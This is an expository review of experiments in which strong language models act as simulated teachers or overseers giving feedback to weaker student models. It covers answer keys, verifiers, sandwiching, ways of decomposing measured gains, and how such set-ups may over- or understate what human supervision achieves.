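# Strong models as simulated teachers for weaker models: what the experiments show and where they mislead

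## What a simulated teacher is and why researchers use one

A simulated teacher is a language model that gives another model feedback in place of a human teacher, expert or overseer. The other model, called the student, attempts a task, reads the feedback and tries again. Researchers use simulated teachers to find out how well models use feedback, to train them to use it better, and to test kinds of human supervision that would cost too much to try with people.

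*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) includes several of these exchanges. In one, the student, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to find an approximate formula for the solution of a differential equation between x = −1 and x = 1. The equation contains a number ε that is close to zero, and equations of that type often have boundary layers, thin strips in which the solution changes very quickly. The student concluded that there were no layers at the two ends and gave a wrong formula. The teacher, a model with the reference solution in its prompt, replied that the mistake started with this conclusion. The student then added a layer at each end but got their shape wrong. The teacher wrote that the term −2y should not be in the student's equation for the left-hand layer. The student rescaled the variable,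 found that the term dropped out, did the same on the right, and arrived at the correct formula, exp(−(x+1)/ε) + exp((x−1)/ε). Neither of the teacher's published hints contains that formula.

Most experiments of this type have a student, a teacher, privileged information, a verifier and a limit on the number of turns. Privileged information is anything the teacher sees and the student doesn't. If it contains the correct answer or solution, it is an answer key, which the teacher in the example had. The verifier is an automatic check that decides whether an answer is correct, either by comparing it with the reference or by running the student's program on test cases. The episode ends if the verifier accepts the answer; otherwise, the teacher writes a hint. The turn limit is usually low. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026)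 trained its main models on conversations of at most four turns and tested them on ten.

### Ability and information

The teacher in the example knew something the student didn't. Whether it was also the more capable model is a separate matter, and Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, write the protocol down in a way that makes the separation easy to see. In slightly simplified notation, the teacher draws its feedback f from a probability distribution:

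f ~ π_T( · | x, a, h, z )

Here x is the problem, a is the student's latest attempt, h is any earlier conversation still in the prompt, and z is the privileged information. The teacher's ability comes from the model itself, π_T, so a researcher can vary ability and information separately, by swapping the model or by adding a worked solution to z.

Klissarov and colleagues argue that good feedback on checkable tasks requires "information asymmetry" rather than a superior model, so the teacher can be the same model as the student with the solution added to its prompt. This is plausible because comparing someone's working with a correct solution is usually much easier than producing the solution.

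Measuring what a teacher's ability adds beyond the information it is given requires holding that information fixed. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this by comparing two conditions with the same prompt. In one, the student model received the correct answer, plus the worked solution where the dataset had one, and wrote feedback on its own failed attempt. In the other, GPT-4.1 mini, which they judged better at giving feedback, wrote the feedback from the same material. Any difference between the two comes from which model wrote the feedback. In a third condition, the student learned only that its answer was wrong.

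Cupiał and colleagues varied both the teacher model and the information it had about the answer. They took thirteen open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), ranging from 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, and had each one teach every model, including itself. Some of the resulting 169 pairs had a teacher much weaker than its student. The teachers in this main experiment had no answer key. In a smaller experiment with four models from one family, the researchers compared teachers that had no key, only the final answer, or, on the mathematics and programming problems, the full solution.

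| | Teacher has no answer key | Teacher has the answer or solution |
|---|---|---|
| Same model as the student | Cupiał and colleagues, self-feedback | Klissarov and colleagues; Cook and colleagues; Jiang and colleagues, self-written feedback |
| Different model | Cupiał and colleagues, main experiment | Jiang and colleagues, feedback from GPT-4.1 mini; Cupiał and colleagues, smaller experiment |

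The table's two columns overlap a little. Cook and colleagues define the teacher's private knowledge as everything available to the teacher but not to the student. That can include a solution, a verifier's output, details missing from a vague question, facts a different model learned in training, or what a human user knows. By this definition, part of a stronger model's ability is also information. Ability and information still seem worth separating because a researcher can delete a solution from a prompt and rerun the experiment, but can't do that with what a model learned in training.

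Cupiał and colleagues found that the model that was better at solving problems was often not the better teacher. A teacher has to work out what a particular student did wrong and explain it in terms the student can act on, and a model can be good at olympiad problems without being good at that.

### What each use requires of the teacher

To measure how well a student model takes correction, researchers need hints good enough that if the student still fails after ten of them, the fault is the student's. The hints have to be accurate and specific without giving the answer away, since a student could copy the answer without correcting its mistake. Jiang and colleagues gave their teacher the answer and the full record of earlier attempts, and prompted it to explain the error without revealing the answer. A filter then masked the answer wherever it still appeared in the feedback. For long multiplication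 they also masked the intermediate products, because a student that has those only needs to add them up. The teacher in such a test doesn't have to resemble a real person, and it helps if it is unrealistically good, because when a student can't use near-perfect feedback, improving the feedback won't fix the problem.

Training requires less of the teacher than testing does. Klissarov and colleagues and Cook and colleagues both turn ordinary mathematics problems into conversations and reward the student when it reaches the right answer within the turn limit. Because training uses a great many conversations, the teacher has to take little compute to run, but it also has to help often enough that the student solves some of the hard problems. Cook and colleagues could use a frozen copy of the student, which doesn't change as the student learns. When they tried stronger teachers, the choice of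 teacher mattered much less in training than at test time. This may work partly because the reward comes from the verifier, so a wrong answer earns nothing whatever the teacher wrote, and a bad hint mostly wastes a conversation. Leakage would be more harmful, since it would reward the student for copying, but Klissarov and colleagues checked for it when they evaluated existing models and flagged only about 0.3% of cases on average.

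Standing in for a human expert is the most demanding use of a simulated teacher, because the teacher has to behave like the person it replaces. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied how to train models on tasks with no verifier when expert judgment is scarce, for example because few people are qualified to judge the work or because assessing each piece properly takes too long. They had one small model write short stories and another write plans for AI safety experiments. They used much stronger models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, as the expert, which wrote a long assessment of each piece and then scored it.

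A simulated expert can grade far more stories by an 8-billion-parameter model than a panel of novelists realistically could, which allows experiments that would be impractical with people. Ye and Benton trained the students directly on the expert's scores, using up to about 100,000 graded samples, to establish how good they could get. Researchers can then measure how much of that improvement other methods achieve with fewer expert scores. This share is called the performance gap recovered.

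The drawback is that the strong model's judgment becomes the definition of quality. If Claude Opus 4.1 judges fiction poorly, a student that learns to earn high scores from it still counts as a success, and nothing inside the experiment would reveal the problem. Ye and Benton acknowledge that their stand-in simplifies actual expert preferences. They also report that its scores for the same piece of writing vary, with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. But random variation is the easy part of human fallibility to imitate. People also have systematic blind spots, which a language model may not share.

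### Sandwiching

The idea of testing supervision on a small scale predates these experiments and comes from work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. This problem was hard to study in 2022 because no system broadly exceeded human ability. Ajeya Cotra had suggested a way around this in 2021, called "sandwiching", and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed it into an experimental design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*.

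Researchers choose a task on which the model has more of the relevant knowledge than non-experts but less than experts. The non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model. They can question, prompt or retrain it, but they can't consult the experts or anything the experts have written. Bowman and colleagues borrow an example from Cotra, in which people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical textbook.

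The experiment runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced it performs well. The experts join only after that, to examine the result and compare it with what the same model does under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the method of supervision and start over. The goal is a method that works in the inner loop on the first attempt, because in the real case there will be no experts to catch mistakes.

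Bowman and colleagues simplified this setup for their own trial. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so the answer sheet could replace the experts. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and they never saw the answer sheet, which the researchers used afterwards for scoring. People working with the model did better than the people or the model alone.

The effect of replacing a person with a model depends on which person is replaced. Ye and Benton replaced the expert, and they also brought the expert in much earlier. In their design, a cheap grader about as capable as the student scores the student's work during training, and the expert corrects the grader at intervals. The design has no non-experts, so it doesn't address the original question of whether people can supervise work they can't fully judge. Ye and Benton ask how few expert judgments are enough,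 assuming the expert can judge perfectly well but lacks the time. This is a reasonable question, and they say plainly that it is their focus. However, their description of the set-up as analogous to humans supervising stronger models is odd, because the supervisor here is much stronger than the student.

The experiments with worked solutions also change when the overseer sees the answers. Bowman and colleagues withheld them from the overseers until the work was over, but the overseer in the differential-equation episode had them from the start.

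### The missing answer key

The main worry about simulated teachers is that a human overseer of a capable system usually has no answer key. Someone who had the solution would seldom need to ask the system for it. Bowman and colleagues describe their non-experts as having "no straightforward way to be certain" that their decisions are right. They chose that condition because they expect everyone to be in it with more capable models.

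Cupiał and colleagues treat the conditions in which the teacher sees the answer or solution as upper bounds, partly because these are often unavailable. But even their teachers without a key have help that a human overseer would lack. The teacher steps in only after the verifier has marked an answer wrong, and it is prompted to identify the student's most important mistake, so it knows that there is a mistake to find. A person reviewing a proof or a research plan has to decide first whether there is one, and will sometimes "correct" work that was fine.

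How much the answer key matters depends on whom the teacher represents. Some people do have something like a key. A programmer with a failing test knows that the code is wrong and roughly where, and Cook and colleagues imitate this by showing the teacher test results. A user who asks for a shorter summary knows what she wants. Klissarov and colleagues present their set-up as an approximation of how users correct models, which seems fair for users like these. But it assumes far too much knowledge for someone judging a plan for a new safety experiment, who has no tests or reference solution.

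A key can also make a teacher worse than a person would be. In another of the exchanges that Klissarov and colleagues published, the question asked for a leading-order approximation, one whose error vanishes as ε goes to zero. The student's first answer was

1 + (e/2)(1 + erf(x/√(2ε))) + H(x)(e^(1−x) − e),

where erf is a smooth S-shaped curve and H is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. The verifier rejected it, the teacher called the step term incorrect, and the student switched to

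1 + ½(1 + erf(x/√(2ε))) e^(1−x),

which the researchers present as a successful use of feedback. Yet if one subtracts the second formula from the first, the difference is nowhere larger than about the square root of ε. Both are valid leading-order approximations. A mathematician with no answer key could well have accepted the first.

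## What a measured gain contains

An answer key can raise or lower a result, and it is only one factor in the reported improvement. The student also gets extra attempts, and a verifier stops it once it answers correctly. Describing the interaction formally makes it easier to see how much each factor adds.

### The student's partial view

Klissarov and colleagues model the interaction as a partially observable Markov decision process. This is a standard way to describe an agent that acts step by step without seeing everything that affects the outcome. It consists of states, actions, observations, a rule for how one state leads to the next, and a reward. At turn t the state is

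s_t = (z, o_t)

where z is the privileged information and o_t is the conversation so far. The teacher sees both, while the student sees only o_t. An action is a message, and the next state is the old one with the new messages added to the conversation. The reward is 1 if the verifier accepts an answer within the turn limit and 0 otherwise.

For the student, the teacher is part of the environment. If a researcher swaps the teacher or adds a worked solution to z, the student faces a different decision process, even though the problem is the same. A measured gain is therefore specific to one combination of student, teacher and information, and may change a lot if any of them changes.

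Because hints follow only rejected answers, Klissarov and colleagues say the feedback can be read as an "augmented reward observation". The student learns from any hint, even a useless one, that its last answer earned no reward, and this reliable information comes from the verifier.

### Counting the improvement

Cupiał and colleagues use these definitions:

- acc@K is the share of problems that the student solves within K attempts, including the first.
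- Raw gain is acc@K − acc@1.
- Normalized gain is (acc@K − acc@1) / (1 − acc@1), the share of initially failed problems that the student goes on to solve.

Suppose one student goes from 40% to 70% and another from 80% to 95%. The raw gains are 30 and 15 points, but the normalized gains are 50% and 75%. Normalizing keeps a strong student from looking bad just because it had little left to gain. The two students still aren't fully comparable, though, since the problems the stronger one failed are probably harder.

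Neither gain reflects how quickly the student improves, so Cupiał and colleagues also average accuracy over all ten attempts. They report the jump from the first attempt to the second separately, because a very large jump can mean that the student's first answer was merely in the wrong format.

Raw and normalized gain are described as isolating the improvement due to "the teacher's feedback and iterative reasoning". That is accurate, but each measure combines the two effects in one number. A student that tries again without a teacher has also reasoned iteratively.

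### Retries, advice and the key

Researchers can separate the causes of a gain by running the same student on the same problems under several conditions, with the same number of attempts in each. The figures in this table are invented.

| Condition | Problems solved out of 100 | Added |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 40 | |
| Ten attempts, no teacher | 55 | 15 from retries |
| Ten attempts, teacher without the key | 65 | 10 from advice |
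| Ten attempts, teacher with the key | 75 | 10 from the key |

The raw gain in the last row is 35 points, and the normalized gain is 58%. The feedback-specific gain, which is the improvement with a teacher minus the improvement from retries alone, is 20 points when the teacher has the key and 10 when it doesn't. Using the student's full rise from 40 to 75 to estimate the effect of advice from a teacher without the key would overstate that effect by a factor of 3.5.

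Retries help because another sample may be right by luck, the student gets more computation, and it may fix its formatting. Cupiał and colleagues measured average gains of 8 to 21 points from retries alone, depending on the set of problems. In the extreme case, a student answering a four-option multiple-choice question can cross off each rejected option and is certain to be right by the fourth attempt, whatever the teacher writes. Jiang and colleagues considered this risk and found that their models seldom eliminated options this way. The models tended to keep returning to the same one or two options, even after being told they were wrong.

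Advice and the key are harder to separate than the table suggests. In the programming problems that Cupiał and colleagues used, the teacher without a key still sees how many tests the student's program passed and, where available, details of the first failure. In their grid puzzles, where the student has to infer a rule from a few examples, the teacher gets a report on how the student's grid differs from the hidden target. Some of the gain attributed to advice on these problems may come from the teacher passing on what the verifier found.

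The key also adds little for a teacher that can already solve the problem, though it may add a lot for a weak one. Some of the 10 points could be leakage. The split is still useful, but its parts are specific to the models and problems in the experiment, and any part after the first can be negative.

### What the verifier adds

All the figures in the table, including the 55, depend on the verifier. The episode ends at the first correct answer, so the student can't abandon that answer and the teacher can't criticize it. Jiang and colleagues note that accuracy in their experiment can't fall from one round to the next "by construction". Even a teacher that wrote nonsense would probably show a positive raw gain. Harmful advice shows up only when the student finishes below its retry baseline, as several students did when Cupiał and colleagues had them write their own feedback.

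Without a verifier, trying again can lower accuracy. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open-weight models reconsider their own answers without any new information. The tasks were yes/no reading questions, school mathematics and causal inference. The second pass lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. So even the 15 points from "retries alone" come from both the student's new answers and the verifier, which determines when to stop.

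### An overseer without a verifier

A simple model shows what changes when a person has to do the verifier's job. Suppose the person reviews every answer once, and the student revises only the answers that the person objects to. The letters below are new and have nothing to do with the earlier notation for the teacher's feedback:

- a is the student's accuracy on the first try.
- c is the chance that the overseer notices a wrong answer.
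- r is the chance that the student then repairs it.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the chance that the overseer objects to a right answer.
- h is the chance that the student then abandons the right answer for a wrong one.

A share 1 − a of the answers start out wrong, and a fraction c·r of these become right. A share a start out right, and a fraction f·h of these become wrong. Therefore

gain = (1 − a)·c·r − a·f·h

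With a verifier, c is 1 and f is 0, so the gain is (1 − a)·r. Dividing this by 1 − a gives the normalized gain, which after one revision is r. The usual experiments therefore measure how often a student repairs errors that the verifier has already found, and they give no information about c, f or h.

In an invented example, a student is right 60% of the time. If the verifier is a perfect gate, sending back every wrong answer and no right ones, and r = 0.5, the gain is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 points. If a person with c = 0.6, r = 0.4, f = 0.2 and h = 0.3 replaces the verifier, the student repairs 9.6 answers in every hundred and spoils 3.6, so the gain is only 6 points. When the values are changed in the order c, r, f, missed errors account for 8 points of the 14-point drop, less successful repairs for 2.4 and false alarms for 3.6.

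I chose r = 0.4 for the person because someone who rightly suspects an error may still blame the wrong step.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats detecting, locating and correcting an error as three abilities that researchers can measure separately. In the formula, c covers detection, while r combines locating and correcting the error, so r depends on both the overseer and the student.

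Zhang arrives at the same equation for models that revise their own work, with a "recovery rate" in place of c·r and a "harm rate" in place of f·h. His data show how much the starting accuracy matters. Llama-3.1-8B, on school mathematics, and Llama-3.1-70B, on reading questions, both corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The 8B model changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones, and the 70B model only 5%. Yet the 8B model gained 25.5 points, because it started at 17% accuracy and had few right answers to lose, while the 70B model started at 89% and lost 1.1 points.

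Setting the gain to zero gives the accuracy above which the overseer does more harm than good:

a* = c·r / (c·r + f·h)

For the invented overseer this is 0.24/0.30, or 80%. If the same person reviewed a student that is right 90% of the time, the student's accuracy would fall to 87%. If the student were right 99% of the time, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.8% for the review to help, with the other numbers unchanged.

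They probably wouldn't stay the same. A better student's remaining errors may be harder to notice and repair. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* reports that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and suggests that the stronger model's errors were "deeper". But a better student may also defend right answers better, which would lower h. The overseer's manner could affect h too. When Zhang tried five ways of asking models to reconsider their answers to the reading questions, more forceful instructions to switch increased harmful changes more than helpful ones.

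Students can also treat advice with more caution. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) describes a method in which the student tests whatever it extracts from feedback before committing to it. This method handled corrupted information better than simply accumulating it did, provided that the student had a reliable way to detect what was false, so the student still needs something like a verifier.

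More rounds don't remove the problem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, worked out what happens when a model revises repeatedly, using a split between keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones that *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had introduced. In the notation used here, accuracy after t rounds is

acc_t = a* − (1 − c·r − f·h)^t · (a* − a)

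so the break-even accuracy is also the ceiling. With the invented person, the student goes from 60% to 66%, 70% and 73%, and then creeps towards 80%. With the perfect gate it goes to 80%, 90% and 95%, and approaches 100%.

This equation assumes that the rates stay constant from round to round. Yang and colleagues found that it fit closely over five rounds in which models answered the same question again. It is less likely to fit a human overseer, because people tend to miss the same things twice. Suppose the invented overseer never raises a false alarm but always misses the same 40% of the student's errors. With c = 0.6 in every round, the equation predicts that accuracy will approach 100%, but it would stop at 84% because the overseer would never catch 16 of the original 40 errors.

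### When learning from feedback is provable

Blind spots of this type also matter in the theory of learning from feedback. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that chooses an action in each round, such as an answer, and receives feedback in words but never sees its reward. The agent's regret is the total reward it misses by not choosing the best action every time. The agent considers hypotheses, which are descriptions of the task that specify how good each action is and what feedback it would receive. For a film recommender, a hypothesis might be a description of what the user likes.

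They prove that an agent can learn under these conditions:

- The true hypothesis is among those the agent considers.
- For any hypothesis, the agent can work out how good each action would be if that hypothesis were true.
- The agent can judge how well a piece of feedback fits a hypothesis. Formally, it has access to a loss between 0 and 1, which is 0 when the two are consistent.
- The feedback is unbiased. Averaged over the feedback that the true hypothesis would produce, no other hypothesis has a lower loss than the true one.

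The HELiX algorithm discards hypotheses that fit the feedback badly. If one action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it tries the action with the highest reward under the most optimistic of them. Over T rounds, regret grows at most roughly as T^(3/4), multiplied by factors for the number of hypotheses and the difficulty of the problem. As long as those factors don't grow too quickly with T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

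The last condition, that errors in the feedback average out, is the most relevant to human oversight. If they don't, the bound on regret gains a term that grows with the number of rounds, so the guarantee no longer rules out a permanent loss. A reviewer who always trusts well-written proofs can mislead the student indefinitely, while occasional random misreadings do less harm. A simulated teacher with a correct solution in its prompt seems less likely to have this kind of bias, which is a reason to expect its results to overstate what people would achieve.

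The theorem applies only to HELiX, so it doesn't imply that a language model will learn whenever the feedback is good. Xu and colleagues conjecture that just showing a model the history and asking for its next action has no such guarantee. They checked one consequence of the assumptions in ten games of Battleship, where their language-model version of HELiX included the true hypothesis among its candidates at about 96% of the steps. However, the feedback came from the rules of the game, which have no blind spots.

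### How a simulator can understate human help

Xu and colleagues also show how much the type of feedback matters. In their example, the agent must find a hidden chain of L reasoning steps, each with a fixed number of options. Their measure of difficulty is roughly the longest run of attempts in which each one can still leave the agent unsure about the next. The last column gives the approximate upper limit of this measure for five steps with ten options each.

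| Feedback | Difficulty grows with | Five steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole chain is correct | options^L | 100,000 |
| Where the first mistake is | options × L | 50 |
| How to correct the first mistake | L | 5 |
| The complete correct chain | constant | 1 |

Most of the experiments described so far forbid the teacher to give the last type of feedback, and the instruction to identify a mistake keeps many hints close to the second type. A human expert has no such restriction. If she knows the missing step, she can write it down, which helps when the goal is a correct proof or a sound plan. A result obtained under the ban may therefore greatly underestimate what a knowledgeable person could contribute to the finished work.

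Simulated teachers also tend to have short memories. In the main experiment by Cupiał and colleagues, the prompts kept only one earlier turn, so a teacher could repeat a hint that had already failed. The teacher also started each problem with no memory of the previous ones. A person who had watched a student make the same mistake on thirty problems would look for it in the next, which would raise c and probably r.

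Klissarov and colleagues note that their simulated teacher does not select problems, whereas human teachers build a curriculum partly from the mistakes they see. A person can also interrupt a half-finished solution, while the simulated teacher can respond only after the verifier has rejected a complete answer.

The retry baseline can hide human help too. A reviewer who is excellent at spotting wrong answers but has nothing useful to say about them would show a feedback-specific gain of about zero in an experiment with a verifier, because the student without a teacher already learns from the verifier when it is wrong. Without a verifier, the student would rely on her to know which problems to retry, and her help could account for all 15 of the points credited to retries in the invented table.

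## Tests of how well students use feedback from a teacher that knows the answer

Some early experiments gave weaker models explanations instead of corrections. *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) took students that write out their reasoning before answering and replaced that reasoning with a teacher's. The student had one attempt and wasn't told whether its own answer would have been wrong. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require combining several facts, the small model Flan-T5-Large got 58% right with its own reasoning and 63% with reasoning from the larger Flan-T5-XL. When the smaller model taught the larger one, accuracy fell. Explanations written by people helped more than those from models, but this comparison doesn't separate teaching ability from access to the correct answer. The human explanations came with the datasets and explain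 the correct answer, while the model teachers had to work it out themselves.

In a further experiment, the teacher predicted how much an explanation would help the student on each question and explained only the most promising ones. When the teacher had the answer key, explaining 40% of the questions raised the student's score to 71%, but explaining all of them brought it back down to 63% because some of the explanations were wrong. With a fifth of the questions explained, choosing them this way added up to 2 points when the teacher had to rely on its own answers, compared with up to 7 points when it had the key. Much of the key's value here was that the teacher could use it to identify which questions not to explain, as a verifier does in experiments that include one.

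### A simulated user

Later in 2023, *MINT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues) used GPT-4 to simulate a user who comments on work in progress. The student had five turns to run Python code or act in a text-based household simulator, and could propose up to two solutions. In the comparison condition, the simulated user said only that a solution was wrong. The difference between the two conditions is therefore close to the gain from the comments themselves.

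Across 586 problems, students other than GPT-4 gained between 1.7 and 17.2 points on average from GPT-4's comments, while GPT-4 went from 69.5% to 68.8%. Gains varied widely by task. Claude 2 gained 26.9 points in the household simulator but only 2.8 on reasoning problems. One likely explanation is that a comment in the simulator can name the next action, whereas a student that gets a hint about a mathematics problem still has to solve it.

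Wang and colleagues also gave one student, GPT-3.5, seven teachers. GPT-4 raised its success rate by 15.2 points, but a version of GPT-3.5 with a longer context window lowered it by 10.4, and Llama 2 70B Chat lowered it by 14. CodeLlama 34B Instruct, which solved far fewer problems than the student, raised it by 3.2. This fits the later finding that better problem-solvers are often not better teachers.

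Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4's comments with human-written ones to see whether GPT-4 could reasonably substitute for a person. Raters found GPT-4's comment more helpful in 54.9% of cases, the human's in 8.8%, and the two equally helpful in the rest. A second comparison is more important, because a comment can sound helpful without being so. In it, GPT-3.5 continued its work after one turn of feedback and succeeded 32.7% of the time with the human comments and 33.6% with GPT-4's.

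This is decent evidence that the simulation was close to those annotators for that student. But the annotators spent an average of 96 seconds on each comment, and an expert who followed a problem over several turns might have done better. Equal totals could also hide differences, because two teachers can get the same score by helping with different problems.

### Novice and expert programmers

Han, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *CONVCODEWORLD*, had GPT-4o play two kinds of programmer. The novice puts compiler errors and test results into words, and sometimes guesses at the cause. The expert compares the student's program with correct reference code, and they cite *MINT* for this practice. Students had up to ten rounds of feedback on 1,140 Python problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by each of four of the 21 students. "Tests" means the student saw the results of the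 complete test suite.

| Student | First attempt | Tests only | Tests and novice | Expert only | Tests and expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.0 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 89.7 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.4 | 64.8 | 70.8 | 86.7 | 91.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 35.2 | 37.5 | 48.2 | 82.8 | 83.1 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 21.8 | 23.0 | 30.5 | 61.7 | 55.2 |

On top of the test results, the novice's feedback added only 2 points to GPT-4's score but almost 11 to DeepSeek-Coder's. DeepSeek-Coder, the weaker student, apparently needed the error message put into words. Without test results, the novice's feedback did not help GPT-4, whose score stayed at 46.0%, presumably because its programs nearly always compiled and the novice had no error to report.

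The expert's comments made a much bigger difference. With them, and without seeing any test results, GPT-4 solved 81% of the problems it had initially failed. CodeLlama did worse with both the comments and test results than with the comments alone, and Han and colleagues suspect that weaker models struggle with complex feedback.

Some of the expert's effect could come from leakage, where the teacher's comments reveal the answer. Han and colleagues checked for this by searching the comments for references to the "ground truth code", which the teacher had instructions not to mention. Such references appeared in 2.5% of GPT-4o's comments and 51.1% of GPT-4's. This check identifies teachers that break the instruction, but it doesn't measure leakage very well. A comment can mention the reference code without revealing any of it, and a comment that never mentions the code can still reveal the fix.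 One comment that they present as acceptable spells out the correct call to the function that creates a ZIP archive, including all its arguments, so if that call was the only bug, the student just had to copy it.

They also tried giving students the reference code itself, which is more informative. After one round, GPT-4 solved 97.9% of the problems with the code and 70.0% with the expert's comments, while GPT-4o solved 79.7% and 68.5%. GPT-4o therefore failed a fifth of the problems even with a correct program in its prompt, and better advice would not have fixed that. If 79.7% is the best GPT-4o could do in one round, the comments closed 61% of the gap between its first attempt and that score. For GPT-4, which made better use of the code, the comments closed only 46% of the corresponding gap.

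### Where students stop improving

Jiang and colleagues studied the problems that remain unsolved after ten attempts. Their students were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, and they used nine tasks:

- AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and MATH-500, both in mathematics.
- GPQA, which has difficult multiple-choice questions in science, and MMLU and MMLU Pro, which have multiple-choice questions in many subjects.
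- TriviaQA and PopQA, which ask for facts.
- Multiplication of five-digit numbers, in ordinary notation and in base 16.

The teacher had a worked solution for AIME, MATH-500, GPQA and the multiplications, and only the final answer for the rest. The filter masked only the complete correct answer, so hints could still describe most of the solution.

The lowest of the three feedback levels serves as a retry baseline, because the student learned only that its answer was wrong. Compared with this baseline, feedback from GPT-4.1 mini raised AIME accuracy by 26.7 points for Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick and by 33.3 points for Llama 4 Scout, or eight and ten more problems out of 30. On GPQA, it raised accuracy by between 6.6 and 13.1 points. The students did use feedback, then, but most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, after which accuracy leveled off. Even the best students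 finished 15–25% below what Jiang and colleagues call their target accuracy on AIME, and 3–8% below it on GPQA. Jiang and colleagues call this shortfall "feedback friction".

No student scored above 20% on base-16 multiplication, where the filter left the intermediate products visible, unlike in ordinary multiplication. A student that fails even when it can see these products probably can't add reliably in base 16, which is a different problem from ignoring the teacher.

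Klissarov and colleagues tested somewhat newer models, GPT-5 and three sizes of Gemini 2.5, on the applied mathematics problems of HardMath2, the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI, competitive programming problems from Codeforces, and BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. All four models improved over the turns but left many problems unsolved. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, solved 20% of the ARC-AGI puzzles and 33% of the Codeforces problems by the last turn, and later training raised both figures. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these students, so the scores are out of date.

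Larger models generally gained more. GPT-5 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2, although their first attempts were about equally accurate. Klissarov and colleagues attribute the low rate of leaks to how well "the Gemini and GPT models" follow instructions, which suggests that GPT models also worked as teachers. If GPT-5 taught itself, better hints may explain part of its advantage.

They estimate a leak rate of 0.3%, using a text search and a model that compares each hint with the solution. They argue that such rare leaks can't explain the differences between students. This is convincing for leaks of complete solutions, but both methods look for the whole solution, so they would miss a hint that gives away only the decisive step.

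*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026) compares how a large and a small model revised flawed responses with and without user feedback. On the more natural of the two datasets, feedback raised the share of resolved issues from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. The small model gained more percentage points, but the large model still seems to have used feedback better, consistent with the finding about size, because its gain equals 63% of the issues it left unresolved without feedback, compared with 36% for the small model. The users didn't necessarily know a correct answer, and the evaluation measures whether the revision dealt with the user's complaint, which is easier than being correct.

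### Resistance, inability and bad feedback

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the remaining failures are mostly due to students resisting good feedback. They had another model, o4-mini, read the conversations in which the two Claude students never reached the answer and assign a cause to each failure.

| Task | Student resisted the feedback | Feedback was bad | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
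| GPQA | 86–100% | 0–14% | 0% |
| TriviaQA | 72% | 25–28% | 0–3% |
| MMLU Pro | 63–65% | 28–31% | 6–7% |

Two people labelled a sample by hand and agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time. Some of the percentages represent very few problems. A shortfall of 15–25 points on AIME is about five to seven problems, and the 86% and 14% on GPQA would match six and one out of seven problems.

The target accuracy seems to depend on the same labels. Jiang and colleagues define it as the accuracy of an ideal student that uses all the feedback it receives, and refer to the error analysis for the calculation. They don't give a formula, but the natural reading is

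target accuracy = final accuracy + share of problems unsolved because of resistance

If a student finishes at 80% and o4-mini attributes 14 of the other 20 points to resistance, the target is 94%. On this reading, the 14-point shortfall is just the percentage of all problems that o4-mini labeled as resistance, so it isn't separate evidence that students resist feedback.

The 96% agreement makes the accuracy of the labels look easier to judge than it is. The instructions gave o4-mini a category for problems beyond the student's knowledge, but it attributed every AIME failure to resistance. A student that understands a hint but can't carry it out may look much like one that ignores it.

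Another difficulty is that the feedback can be bad, as I think it was in one of the published examples of resistance. Asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, Llama 4 Scout chose wheat and mentioned Norman Borlaug's work on high-yielding varieties. GPT-4.1 mini told it to review the historical timeline and find the crop that came first. Scout answered wheat again. The hint contained no fact that counts against wheat, and wheat is a defensible answer.

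The results also depend on the teacher's ability. GPT-4.1 mini was the "strong" teacher, but Jiang and colleagues chose it because its feedback was about as good as Claude 3.7's and cost less. It wasn't clearly stronger than the Claude students, and it sometimes gave bad feedback even when it had the answer. In a question about a homeowner who had missed her insurance premiums, it kept steering the student towards the wrong legal principle. o4-mini attributed at least a quarter of the failures on TriviaQA and MMLU Pro to bad feedback, but few or none of those on AIME and GPQA. The teacher had only the final answer for the first two and a worked solution for the other two. The tasks differ in other ways, but this suggests that a teacher gives much worse feedback when it has only the final answer.

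Ten attempts are enough to rule out every wrong option on GPQA, MMLU and MMLU Pro, which are multiple choice. Maverick reached about 86% on GPQA when it was told only that its answers were wrong. High final scores on these tasks are therefore weak evidence of how well students use advice. Failures on them are more informative than failures on AIME, because the student could have avoided them by not repeating rejected answers, even if it understood none of the hints.

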